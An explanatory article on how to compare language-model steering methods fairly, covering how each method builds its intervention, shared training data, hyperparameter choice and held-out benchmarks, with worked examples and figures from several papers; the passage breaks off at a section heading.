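# Fair comparison of steering methods for language models: shared training data, held-out benchmarks and hyperparameter search

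## What steering methods are and what a comparison of them measures

A steering method is a procedure that makes a language model show more or less of a chosen behaviour, such as telling the truth, refusing harmful requests or writing in a formal tone. Most steering methods change the numbers the model computes while it generates text and leave its trained weights alone. Writing a better prompt or training the model further can have the same effect, so researchers use both as baselines that a new method should beat. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, ran 23 methods and baselines on the same two models. Papers that propose a method usually rank it against older ones, but the ranking depends on more than the methods themselves. It also depends on the examples each method learned from, the test questions and how carefully someone chose the settings.

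### The basic operation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

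The simplest way to steer is to add something to that running total:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer and one token position. The steering vector v is a direction in the same space, and α is the steering strength, which some papers call the steering factor, coefficient or multiplier. All later layers compute with the shifted activation. With α = 0 the model behaves as it would without steering, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. A very large α tends to ruin the text.

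The vector has to come from somewhere. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes two opposed prompts, for example one about love and one about hate, and subtracts one activation from the other. A single pair brings along every accident of its wording. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over many contrastive pairs instead. A contrastive pair is two texts, one showing the target behaviour and one not. In that work the pair is typically the same multiple-choice question, ending once in the letter of the desired answer and once in the other letter. With N pairs,

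v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the positive and the negative text of pair i. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, hence the name difference-in-means; papers also write DiffMean, DIM or CAA. If activations had only two numbers, and the positive texts averaged (3, 1) and the negative ones (1, 2), then v would be (2, −1). Steering with α = 0.5 would move an activation of (0, 4) to (1, 3.5).

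Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that this v minimises E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖², the average squared distance between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = E(h⁺ − h⁻), an instance of the general fact that the mean minimises squared error. The proof concerns distances between activations, so only a test of the steered model's output can show whether it writes as intended.

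The length of v matters as much as its direction, because the model receives only the product αv. Im and Li tried α from 0.5 to 3 on difference-in-means vectors at their natural length, whereas Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, first scaled such vectors to length one. So α = 2 gives a different steering strength in the two papers. The strength can also differ between methods within one paper, because Im and Li found that a trained classifier gave a vector similar in direction to difference-in-means but much shorter.

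### Other ways of finding an intervention

Several methods still add a vector v and change only how they compute it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. The method often listed as "PCA" in tables of results applies it to the activations of positive examples alone. *Representation Engineering* (2023), the source of the label RepE, applies it to the differences between paired activations, and a closely related method is called LAT (linear artificial tomography). PCA's weakness is that the direction of greatest variation need not be the direction that separates good examples from bad. In Im and Li's data on corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), the two directions were nearly at right angles.

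A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to tell positive activations from negative ones, and its weights can serve as v. The best-known method of this kind is inference-time intervention (ITI), but papers describe it differently. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* describes ITI as using probes to choose a few attention heads (components inside a layer) and then shifting those heads along a difference of means. Im and Li describe it as steering along the classifier's weights, as do Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *ODESTEER*. Rows marked "ITI" in two tables may therefore refer to different methods.

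Learned interventions use gradient training, as fine-tuning does, but train only a small edit to the activations. LoReFT, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, replaces h by

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R selects a few directions in activation space. The edit replaces the components of the activation h in those directions with the new values Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. R, W and b are learned during training. ReFT-r1 is a simpler, related method with a single learned direction, trained jointly to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

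A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. To steer the model, someone finds the feature whose description matches the target and adds that feature's direction to the activations. The result depends on how good the description is. A variant called SAE-A uses labelled examples to pick the feature.

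Zhao and colleagues' own method, ODESteer, takes many small steps where the others take one. At each step it recomputes the direction from the current activation:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + η·v(hₖ)

with η the step size. Ordinary addition of αv is the special case of a single step. The direction comes from a learned function that is high where positive activations are common relative to negative ones, and each step climbs it.

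A single trained SAE supplies directions for many targets, but nobody can choose those targets in advance. The other methods described so far must be fitted separately for each target. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained one network on up to about 16,000 targets to turn a description in plain words into a steering vector. The network can also attempt targets it wasn't trained on. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the best version scored 0.934 on a scale from 0 to 2 for unseen targets, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 on targets it had trained on. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one network for many targets.

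The baselines, prompting and fine-tuning, are simpler. Prompting puts an instruction, often written by another language model, before the user's request. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates the model's weights on examples of the behaviour, and LoRA does this with less compute by training only a small set of added weights. These baselines are hard to beat. Yang and colleagues found no activation method that produced the target behaviour more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects, such as less fluent text or lower accuracy on other tasks.

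### Three sets of data and a judge

A steering method computes its vector or learns its parameters from training data. Training does not set the hyperparameters, such as the layer, α or the learning rate, so the experimenter has to choose them. The experimenter uses validation data, also called the validation split, only to choose hyperparameters, and test data only to compute the final score.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) keeps its validation data separate from the two benchmarks that supply its final scores. It validates on 30 synthetic conflicts between two instructions, such as a system message that requires at least ten words and a user message that allows at most three. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) likewise fixes the vector, layer, position and strength before scoring any of its test formats. *ReFT* also tunes only on development sets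 (another name for validation data), and contrasts this with earlier fine-tuning work that may have tuned directly on the test sets.

Scoring is easy for multiple-choice tests, where one counts correct answers or averages the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. Open-ended answers need a reader, and usually the reader is another language model, the LLM judge, which receives the answer with written criteria and returns a grade. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade each response 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the target concept (C), how well it addresses the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). One of their summary scores is the harmonic mean

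O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with O = 0 if any grade is zero. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, a little under the plain average of 1.67. Grades of 2, 2 and 0 give nothing at all, where the plain average would still be 1.33. The formula itself decides how much a side effect costs, so it belongs to the test as much as the questions do.

### What a reported score depends on

A reported score is then a function of four things:

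score = S(m, D, θ, T)

where m is the method, D the training data, θ the chosen settings and T the test, including its format, metric and judge. The steered model matters as well, and is taken here as the same throughout. Suppose a paper puts method A ahead of method B. The gap is S(A, D_A, θ_A, T_A) − S(B, D_B, θ_B, T_B), and one can walk from the first score to the second by changing one thing at a time:

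| Step | What changes |
|---|---|
| S(A, D_A, θ_A, T_A) − S(A, D_A, θ_A, T_B) | the test |
| S(A, D_A, θ_A, T_B) − S(A, D_B, θ_A, T_B) | the training data |
| S(A, D_B, θ_A, T_B) − S(A, D_B, θ_B, T_B) | the settings |
| S(A, D_B, θ_B, T_B) − S(B, D_B, θ_B, T_B) | the method |

The gap between two methods' scores is the sum of four steps, which come from differences in the test, the data, the settings and the methods themselves. Readers can't tell from two scores in a table how much of the gap comes from the methods. If both methods use the same test, data and settings, the first three steps are zero and the whole gap comes from the methods.

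Two complications follow. The settings cannot literally be equal, since α means different things for vectors of different lengths and LoReFT does not need an α at all. What an experimenter can equalise is the way of choosing them: the same validation split, the same goal, and the same search budget, meaning the number of settings tried or the compute spent trying them. The other complication is that a method's advantage may itself depend on the data. Take these invented scores:

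| | Built from dataset 1 | Built from dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 50 |
| Method B | 59 | 54 |

If steering method A's inventors train it on dataset 1 and copy method B's score from an older paper that used dataset 2, they might report 60 for A and 54 for B. But A might lead by only one point if both methods were trained on dataset 1, and B might lead by four if both were trained on dataset 2. Using the same training data for both methods removes the spurious six-point gap, but the winner still depends on the dataset, so the result should be reported with the dataset's name.

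### Why early results were hard to compare

Few early steering papers controlled all of this. Researchers mostly built and tested each method on its own datasets, often in multiple-choice form, and seldom ran it on data from earlier papers. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluations should do four things they were not doing: use open-ended generation, examine the probabilities behind the text as well as the text itself, allow comparison across behaviours, and measure change against the unsteered model.

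One example for open-ended testing used a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility. Asked in a multiple-choice question whether it authorised a switch to a more formal tone, the steered model chose yes. Removing the answer options changed only T, not the vector, but the model then replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

They also built three test sets, one per behaviour, each from 50 open-ended prompts taken from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. GPT-4 wrote a desired and an undesired continuation for every prompt, and Pres and colleagues measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each. They focused on the quarter of continuations where the unsteered model did worst. On these, ITI raised the log-likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 on average and lowered that of untruthful ones by the same amount. The corrigibility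 vector lowered the log-likelihood of undesired continuations by 0.04, but also slightly lowered that of desired ones. Pres and colleagues concluded that some interventions work less well than earlier papers had reported. But they ran every difference-in-means vector at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2, so the weak results come from one operating point (the combination of settings at which a method is scored) and don't show how well the vectors would work at a better-chosen strength.

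In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated the unreliability further on 36 behaviour datasets. Difference-in-means steered more reliably on datasets where the individual differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ pointed in similar directions. The choice of behaviours can therefore make a method look better than it is, even without any change to its settings.

Im and Li tried to hold the rest fixed. In their multiple-choice experiments, they applied every method at the same layer and the same place in the model. They used validation data to choose each method's multiplier from the same six values, then scored the method on a separate test set. Difference-in-means had the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours; on refusal it reached 90 per cent, compared with 80 for the classifier vector they label ITI. In their open-ended test, the classifier vector came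 first on three of the seven. But that test also used new contrastive pairs and multipliers fixed at +1 and −1, so D, θ and T all changed together, and we can't tell whether the question format caused the reversals.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also tested refusal in multiple-choice form on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, but found the opposite order, with 82 per cent for ITI and 78 for difference-in-means. That reversal is probably not meaningful. The accuracies in both papers' tables are all multiples of two points, which suggests 50 test questions, and ITI would then lead by only two questions. The drop in difference-in-means from 90 per cent to 78 between the papers is harder to dismiss, since the method, model and behaviour have the same names in both. The settings may be one reason for the drop, because Ding and colleagues chose α to do well across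 several calibration sets together, while Im and Li used a different rule.

### Best settings or settings fit for use

Even when methods share training data and a test, their settings θ must still be chosen, and the right choice depends on what the reader wants to know. If a researcher wants to know which method can do the most, each method should have its own best settings, perhaps chosen separately for every behaviour. If someone building a product wants to know which method works best in deployment, each method's settings should be chosen once and kept fixed for all prompts.

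Which method scores higher can depend on whether the steering strength α is tuned for each behaviour or shared across behaviours. Suppose method A scores 80 on one behaviour and 40 on another at α = 1, and the reverse at α = 2, while method B scores 70 on both at either strength. A averages 80 to B's 70 when α is tuned for each behaviour, but only 60 when both behaviours share one α.

Ding and colleagues designed their benchmark to reflect deployment, so they choose one strength per method on a calibration split (their name for validation data) and keep it when they alter the prompts. On a hallucination task with the same Llama 2 chat model, the model steered with difference-in-means gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.78 on clean prompts and 0.67 when adversarial role-playing text surrounded the question. Retuning the strength for such prompts might have recovered some of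 the loss, but a user cannot retune for every prompt.

Yang and colleagues report both kinds of result. They measure efficacy and side effects over a range of strengths for each adjustable method, then fix one strength per method and switch the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, prompting kept all of its improvement in the combined score after the switch, while difference-in-means kept 46 per cent. They chose each strength on the same English prompts they used to calculate the English score. This may inflate the English scores of methods with adjustable strength, and so understate how much of their improvement carries over to other languages.

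## Building every method from the same training data

When one steering method learns from better examples than another, a comparison of the two partly measures the quality of the examples. Researchers can address this by building every method from the same dataset or mixture of datasets, but the methods need different inputs. A linear probe needs labels, fine-tuning needs responses to imitate, and a sparse autoencoder already has its directions. Researchers therefore have to convert the shared examples for each method, and every conversion discards some of the information.

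### How one dataset becomes the input of each method

In the AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues made these conversions for twelve methods and baselines. They generated a separate training set for each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each set holds 144 examples, each an instruction followed by a response. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 positive responses, which incorporate the concept. The 72 negative responses are ordinary answers to other instructions. Running the steered model on all 144 texts gives one activation per token at the chosen layer.

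For difference-in-means, every token in a class has equal weight in the average, so a long response counts for more than a short one.

PCA uses only the positive tokens and subtracts their mean before computing a direction. This removes one of the two means that difference-in-means compares.

This version of LAT uses both classes but ignores the labels. It shuffles all the activations into random pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, scales each difference to length one and applies PCA. If both classes supply equally many tokens, only about half of the pairs contain one positive and one negative token.

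A linear probe needs the labels. Each token gets the label of the text it appears in, so even a comma in a positive response counts as a positive example.

Gradient methods need responses to imitate. The supervised steering vector (SSV) method adds a vector v to every token's activation and trains v to maximize the probability of the positive responses. LoReFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning also learn to imitate the positive responses, but each adjusts its own parameters. These methods discard the negative responses, so they learn from 72 examples, while a probe learns from 144. Papers differ on whether SSV uses the negatives. Wu and colleagues describe it as learning from positive responses, whereas Yang and colleagues train it on both.

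ReFT-r1 uses a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It measures how far each activation points along the direction, averages the largest few values in the text, and adds the direction, scaled by that average, to the activations. Training raises the probability of the responses and pushes the smaller values towards zero, so that only a few tokens signal the concept.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are harder to build from shared training data because their directions exist before anyone collects labelled examples. The plain SAE method chooses a feature by its published description. To give SAEs the same labelled data as the other methods, Wu and colleagues added SAE-A, which chooses a feature using the 144 training examples. It records each feature's highest activation in every text, then computes the feature's AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive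 text has a higher value than a random negative one, with ties counting half. For example, if a feature has values of 5, 3 and 1 on three positive texts and 2, 0 and 0 on three negative ones, the positive text has the higher value in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for chance. SAE-A keeps the feature with the highest AUROC.

The labels helped SAE-A detect concepts but not steer. Its average AUROC on separate evaluation texts was 0.92, against 0.70 for the plain SAE, but its average steering score was 0.157, against 0.165, on a scale from 0 to 2. One likely reason is that SAE-A selects features by AUROC, which depends only on the encoder vector, the one that determines when a feature is active. Steering adds the decoder vector, whose effect on the output plays no part in the selection. The plain SAE also had an advantage because Wu and colleagues took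 their concepts from the published descriptions of SAE features, so it could use the same feature whose description had defined the target concept.

Prompting uses none of the 144 examples, only the description of the concept.

Methods that share a training set may still use different data after training, for example when the steering strength is set. Wu and colleagues set it by multiplying a steering factor by the largest activation that each direction produced on their concept-detection texts. For SAEs, however, they took this maximum from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features. When they computed it from their own texts instead, the SAE score fell from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the comparisons showed no significant change.

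### How far the data alone can move a result

One can measure the effect of the data by keeping the method fixed and changing only the examples. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) did this for steering a model to refuse or comply with requests. They computed one difference-in-means vector from each of seven safety datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers each time. They kept the layer, token position, range of strengths and judge the same.

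Three of the seven sets come from the fine-tuning mixture of Tülu-3-8B, an open model whose fine-tuning data are public. Bodin and colleagues also tried all seven vectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but isn't known to have trained on any of these sets. Their score, steerability, counts only prompts where the unsteered model does not already behave as intended. It is the share of those prompts where at least one steering strength produces the intended behaviour in readable text, averaged over the two steering directions.

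| Source of the examples | In Tülu's mixture? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of the mixture | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, rows in the mixture | yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |

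If a paper built its own method from WildGuardMix and a rival method from Do-Not-Answer, it could report a lead of 0.26 on Tülu even if the two methods were otherwise identical.

Bodin and colleagues conclude that a model's own fine-tuning data make stronger vectors. On Tülu, the scores were 0.924–0.990 for datasets in the fine-tuning mixture and 0.730–0.977 for the others. The results for individual datasets support this conclusion less well than the averages do. HH-RLHF isn't in the mixture but scored higher than two of the three datasets that are. The mixture's datasets scored 0.066 higher on average, but only 0.012 higher without Do-Not-Answer. The two halves of CoCoNot scored almost the same. The average difference was larger on Llama, at 0.090, although Llama isn't known to have trained on any of the datasets. A simpler explanation is that some datasets make better vectors for both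 models, whatever the models trained on.

The experiment used only difference-in-means, so it can't show whether changing the dataset would also change the ranking of methods. It also counted a prompt as a success if any strength worked, so most scores are close to the maximum, which would make differences at a single fixed strength hard to see.

Methods built from the same text can still use different data if they take activations from different tokens. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared token positions on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer, and built each vector from 16 source texts. Each source text contained a prompt asking for the behaviour, an answer showing it, or both. They either took the activation at the last token or averaged the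 activations over all tokens. Every condition used the same test questions, and an answer counted as a success only if it showed the target and stayed readable.

| Source text | Last token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

These are success rates averaged over the three models and up to five ways of computing a vector. Reading the last token works better when the text stops before the answer, and averaging works better when the text also includes the answer. Answers alone give the lowest success rates, even though they plainly show the behaviour. Ye and colleagues argue that the useful signal is in the activations just before the model produces the behaviour, and that later activations mostly record that it has happened.

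The rates in the table are the best over a grid of layers and strengths, selected using the test questions. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparisons with five random splits of the questions into validation and test sets. They chose the source layer, intervention layer and strength using only the validation questions. The next table gives the gain in test success over averaging answer-only text, with uncertainty intervals that account for variation across splits, targets and questions. The last column uses a richer prompt, with an instruction, three worked examples and an unfinished answer that stops just before the behaviour would appear.

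| Model | Prompt only, last token | Richer prompt, last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.198 [0.147, 0.249] | 0.253 [0.192, 0.315] |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.287 [0.219, 0.354] | 0.414 [0.325, 0.492] |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.281 [0.208, 0.348] | 0.320 [0.251, 0.388] |

All the intervals lie well above zero. When settings were chosen on the test questions, the gains for the simple prompt were 0.217, 0.313 and 0.305, so choosing them on separate questions lowered the gains by only two or three points. The effect of the source text and token position is large enough to change the ranking of methods in many published tables.

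Two papers can use the same texts and still compute different difference-in-means vectors, because Wu and colleagues average over all tokens and Bodin and colleagues take the last token of the prompt. A shared dataset also can't be the best source for every method, since a prompt without an answer suits a steering vector but LoRA needs an answer to imitate.

Some changes to the data matter less. Braun compared seven types of training prompt for difference-in-means on 36 multiple-choice datasets. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Ye and colleagues found larger effects, possibly because they scored open-ended answers or because they also changed which tokens they read. It is hard to know in advance which changes are harmless, so it is safer to keep the data the same across methods.

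### What the negatives put into the vector

A method that contrasts two groups of texts learns every systematic difference between them, including unintended ones. In AxBench, the positive and negative examples differ in more than the concept. The instructions for the positives come from the concept's own genre (ordinary text, code or mathematics), while those for the negatives come from all three in a ratio of 70:15:15. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses, and the steered model wrote the negative ones. Wu and colleagues reused the same negative instructions for every concept to save money.

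As a simplification, suppose an activation is the sum of a part for the concept, a part for the instruction and a part for the writer. Difference-in-means then gives

v = c + (i⁺ − i⁻) + (w⁺ − w⁻)

where c is the contribution of the concept, i⁺ and i⁻ are the average contributions of the two sets of instructions, and w⁺ and w⁻ those of the two writers. Only c is wanted. For a concept to do with programming errors, the second term would point from mostly ordinary text towards code, and a model steered along v might produce code whether or not it contained an error.

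Yang and colleagues used the same kind of concepts but built matched pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered each instruction twice, once including the concept and once avoiding it. Both sides share the same instruction and writer, so the last two terms cancel. A smaller difference may remain, because the model was allowed to make the positive response less than fully coherent but was asked to make the negative one natural. A vector built from these pairs could therefore contain a little incoherence along with the concept.

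We can't tell from the scores in the two papers how much the matching helped, because the writer, the tested concepts and the choice of steering strength changed along with the negatives. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the linear probe scored 0.11 in AxBench, while Yang and colleagues measured a gain of 0.21 over the unsteered model. The two figures for difference-in-means were closer, with a score of 0.32 in AxBench and a gain of 0.35 in Yang and colleagues' test.

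Ye and colleagues offer a cleaner test, since they changed what they subtracted and kept the intervention the same. Their richer prompt for the target "dog" has an instruction and examples that point to dogs, followed by a last question and an unfinished sentence, which might be about feeling less stressed "with my". An ordinary negative is a prompt of the same form about something else. A closely matched negative keeps only the last question and the unfinished sentence. For vectors computed by averaging, the success rate on Gemma was 0.29 with no subtraction, 0.60 with ordinary negatives and 0.86 with matched ones. On Llama, the rates were 0.17, 0.35 and 0.55. These rates again come from the settings that did best on the test questions, but the differences between them are large.

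In AxBench, LoReFT, LoRA, full fine-tuning and PCA don't use negative examples, so better negatives don't help them. Better negatives could therefore move difference-in-means past one of these methods in the ranking without a change to either method. Researchers should report how they made the negatives, even when every method has access to them.

Pooling several sources creates a related problem. Let p be the share of the positive examples that come from source s, and q the share of the negative examples that come from it. If each source has its own average activation m, and the behaviour adds the same difference d everywhere, then

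v = d + Σₛ (pₛ − qₛ)mₛ

The sum is zero if each source makes up the same share of one class as of the other. Otherwise, the vector also points towards the style of some sources and away from the style of others.

An imbalance between sources may explain one result in Bodin and colleagues. They pooled their data, ranked the examples by several scores that estimate how likely a model is to have trained on a text, and built vectors from the 128 top-ranked examples of each class. With one score, the vector reached a steerability of only 0.489 on Llama, while ten random selections of the same size all reached at least 0.929. WildJailbreak had supplied 29 of the refusals and 74 of the compliant answers, and CoCoNot 41 and 5. So p − q, a source's share of the refusals minus its share of the compliant answers, was −0.35 for WildJailbreak and +0.28 for CoCoNot. The imbalance may not be the whole explanation,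 since on Tülu some selections changed the vector's direction just as much and still steered as well as random ones. A training mixture can easily avoid the imbalance by taking the same share of its positives as of its negatives from each source.

### How many examples, and which ones

The amount of training data can favour one method over another, even when every method uses the same balanced data. LoRA has to fit many parameters, so it may need more examples to work at all than difference-in-means, which only estimates an average.

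Yang and colleagues measured how methods depend on the amount of data, which they call sample efficiency. They trained each method on 6, 12, 36 and 72 of the 144 examples per concept. Let ΔO(n) be the gain over the unsteered model, after training on n examples, in their combined score for concept, relevance and fluency. Sample efficiency is the share of the full gain that remains:

efficiency(n) = 100 · ΔO(n) / ΔO(144)

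A method that gains 0.6 from all the data and 0.3 from 12 examples has an efficiency of 50 per cent at n = 12. Yang and colleagues test every training-set size on the same ten prompts for each of 50 concepts. They leave out methods whose gain from all the data is too small to divide by reliably.

On the 9-billion-parameter model, difference-in-means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few examples. LoRA, ReFT-r1, FLAS and A-PSR needed more examples. FLAS is a network shared across concepts that moves activations in several steps, and A-PSR learns directions for all layers and varies the strength from token to token. A method that keeps most of its effect can still score low if that effect was small to begin with.

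In a separate experiment, they used 24 examples per concept. The next table compares some of the resulting gains on the 9-billion-parameter model with the gains with English prompts in their test of transfer between languages, which used all 144 examples.

| Method | 24 examples | 144 examples |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| LoReFT | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.21 | 0.35 |
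| FLAS | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.09 | 0.69 |

With 24 examples, LoRA came well behind difference-in-means, but with 144 it gained twice as much as difference-in-means did. The two columns come from different prompts and different ways of sampling text, so only the large changes are worth considering. On the 2-billion-parameter model, LoRA was ahead at both training set sizes. Still, an experimenter could honestly report that LoRA loses to difference-in-means or that it wins, depending on whether they chose 24 or 144 examples.

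Part of LoRA's weakness may come from the training schedule. In the main experiment, LoRA updates its weights once per 36 positive examples and goes through the data 24 times, which makes 48 updates with 72 positive examples. With 12 positive examples and the same number of passes, it would make about 24, so a smaller dataset also means less training unless someone adjusts the schedule. Yang and colleagues also kept each method's steering strength at the value that was best with the full data, which may not suit a vector built from a handful of examples.

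Counting examples per concept also understates how much data some methods were trained on. Yang and colleagues started HyperSteer's shared network from a pretrained version, so its six examples for a new concept add to what it had already learned from other concepts. Difference-in-means uses only the examples for the new concept. SAEs are trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. A table that reports "24 examples" for all of these methods gives the correct number of labelled examples but misleads readers about how much data each method used.

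Which examples a method happens to receive matters as well. For this Yang and colleagues defined sample sensitivity. They drew five different sets of 24 examples for each concept, trained every method on each set with the same initial random seed, and generated answers without random sampling so that chance in the wording wouldn't add to the variation. They computed the standard deviation of the five gains for each concept and averaged it over the concepts:

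sensitivity = (1/|C|) Σ_c SD(ΔO_c,1, …, ΔO_c,5)

where C is the set of concepts. On the 2-billion-parameter model, A-PSR had a mean gain of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 0.12, and LoReFT had 0.53 and 0.12. For difference-in-means the sensitivity of 0.04 was larger than the mean gain of 0.03. The control, difference-in-means with randomly reassigned labels, had a gain of −0.02. So with 24 examples on this model, the labels added very little to difference-in-means.

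A sensitivity of 0.12 is for a single concept. If the variation caused by the draw of training examples is independent across concepts, an average over 50 concepts varies by only about 0.12/√50, or 0.017. A-PSR's lead of 0.09 over LoReFT is too large to be explained by variation of that size. In a paper that tests three behaviours from one draw of examples, the same lead could easily be due to chance.

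This gives a second reason to share data, apart from removing the advantage of better examples. The variance of the difference between two methods' scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

If the same sets of examples tend to help both methods, their scores have positive covariance, and the difference between them varies less than it would with separate draws. The benefit is largest for methods that use the examples in similar ways, and may be small for a pair like PCA and LoRA. There is no benefit for prompting, which uses no examples and had a sensitivity of zero.

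Any single number of training examples can favour some methods over others, so a comparison should report results for at least a small and a large number. Wu and colleagues did something similar for ReFT-r1 alone, with 6 to 144 examples on ten concepts, and found that its performance levelled off once it had enough data. Once every method in a table has levelled off, the ranking no longer depends on the number of examples chosen. Until then, readers should know that more data might change it.

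### When identical data are unfair

Making every method use the same data can handicap methods designed for a different kind of data. RePS learns to make a good response more likely than a bad one to the same instruction, so negatives that answer other instructions can't serve as the bad response. A-PSR needs a written instruction for the concept as well as examples. Pairing activations at random removes most of LAT's contrast. UniSteer learns many targets from one mixture and would have little to learn from 24 examples of a single concept. A poor score in these cases could result from how the data was converted for the method rather than from the method itself.

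Methods can need different inputs, but that doesn't justify giving each one its own data. A comparison can fix the source pool, meaning the texts and labels that any method may draw on, and let each method process that pool as its design requires. One method may discard the negative examples, another may pair responses to the same instruction, and a third may read only the last token of the prompt. The paper has to document each conversion so that readers can see what each method received and repeat the step.

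Deciding what counts as new data is the difficult part. Selecting, pairing or relabelling existing examples doesn't add any. Asking a strong language model for better examples does, and other methods might have benefited from those examples too, so using them is acceptable if every method has access to them. The same applies to written instructions. Yang and colleagues sensibly gave A-PSR and the prompting baseline the same instruction for each concept, written by DeepSeek-V3.2.

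The pool also has to contain the data that every method in the table needs. Matched pairs with full responses work for most of them. Difference-in-means can average each side, a probe can use the labels, LoRA can imitate the positive responses, and RePS can compare the two responses in a pair. Some methods can't be used if the negatives are unpaired or the prompts have no responses.

A further run, with each method trained on the data it was designed for, shows how much performance each method loses by using the shared pool. Suppose method A beats method B by five points when both train on the pool, but B wins by two when each trains on its intended data. A is then the better choice for someone who has only data like the pool, and B may be better for someone who can produce the examples it was designed for. Reporting both results shows that B can beat A and that its lead depends on the training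 data. If B loses both times, the objection that the shared data was unfair to it is much weaker.

The person who chooses the shared pool of training data has often invented one of the methods being compared. For example, Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper as the AxBench data. The data isn't necessarily biased as a result, and the best way to check is to repeat the comparison with a pool from another group. Bodin and colleagues' scores for a single method ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across datasets, so a lead of a few points in one pool is weak evidence that a method would also lead in another.

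## Covering an attribute in training and testing on a held-out benchmark

A shared training mixture has to cover every attribute family in the test, because most steering methods learn from examples. A method can't derive a truthfulness vector, for instance, from data without truthful and untruthful answers. If the mixture leaves out an attribute, only methods that can work from a description, such as prompting, have a fair chance on it. Whoever assembles the mixture usually knows the benchmarks, and choosing data with them in mind can look like cheating, but some of this is unavoidable.

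A truthfulness score should reflect how well a method uses what truthful answers have in common, and a method has to rely on this when the test questions differ from the ones it trained on. If it trained on the benchmark's own items, such as a question about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, it may simply have learned the answers.

### Degrees of separation

Researchers use "held-out" for tests at very different distances from the training data. A good score supports a different claim at each distance.

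| What the test shares with training | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| The items | Build a vector from 400 questions and score it on the same 400 | The method can fit the examples it received |
| The dataset | Build it from half of a truthfulness dataset and score it on the other half | It works on new questions of the same kind |
| The attribute | Build it from one truthfulness dataset and score it on another | It learned more than one dataset's habits |
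| The attribute, in another format or language | Build it from English text and score it on Korean prompts | The effect survives that change of form |
| Only the general task | Describe a behaviour that no training example showed | The method can handle new targets |

The distances do not always increase from one row to the next. A Korean test may contain translations of English questions that the experimenter has already used, and switching to a second dataset may be a smaller change than switching formats.

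A high score on the training items is almost no evidence that a method will work on new ones. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's written reasoning would mention a hint planted in the question. The probes had an AUROC of 1.00 on the training examples in every setting, but only 0.61 to 0.70 on new questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where 0.5 is chance. Each activation has thousands of dimensions, and each probe had only a few hundred training examples. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two classes, even if the labels are random. The test figures are also a little high, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same test questions.

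### New questions from the same dataset

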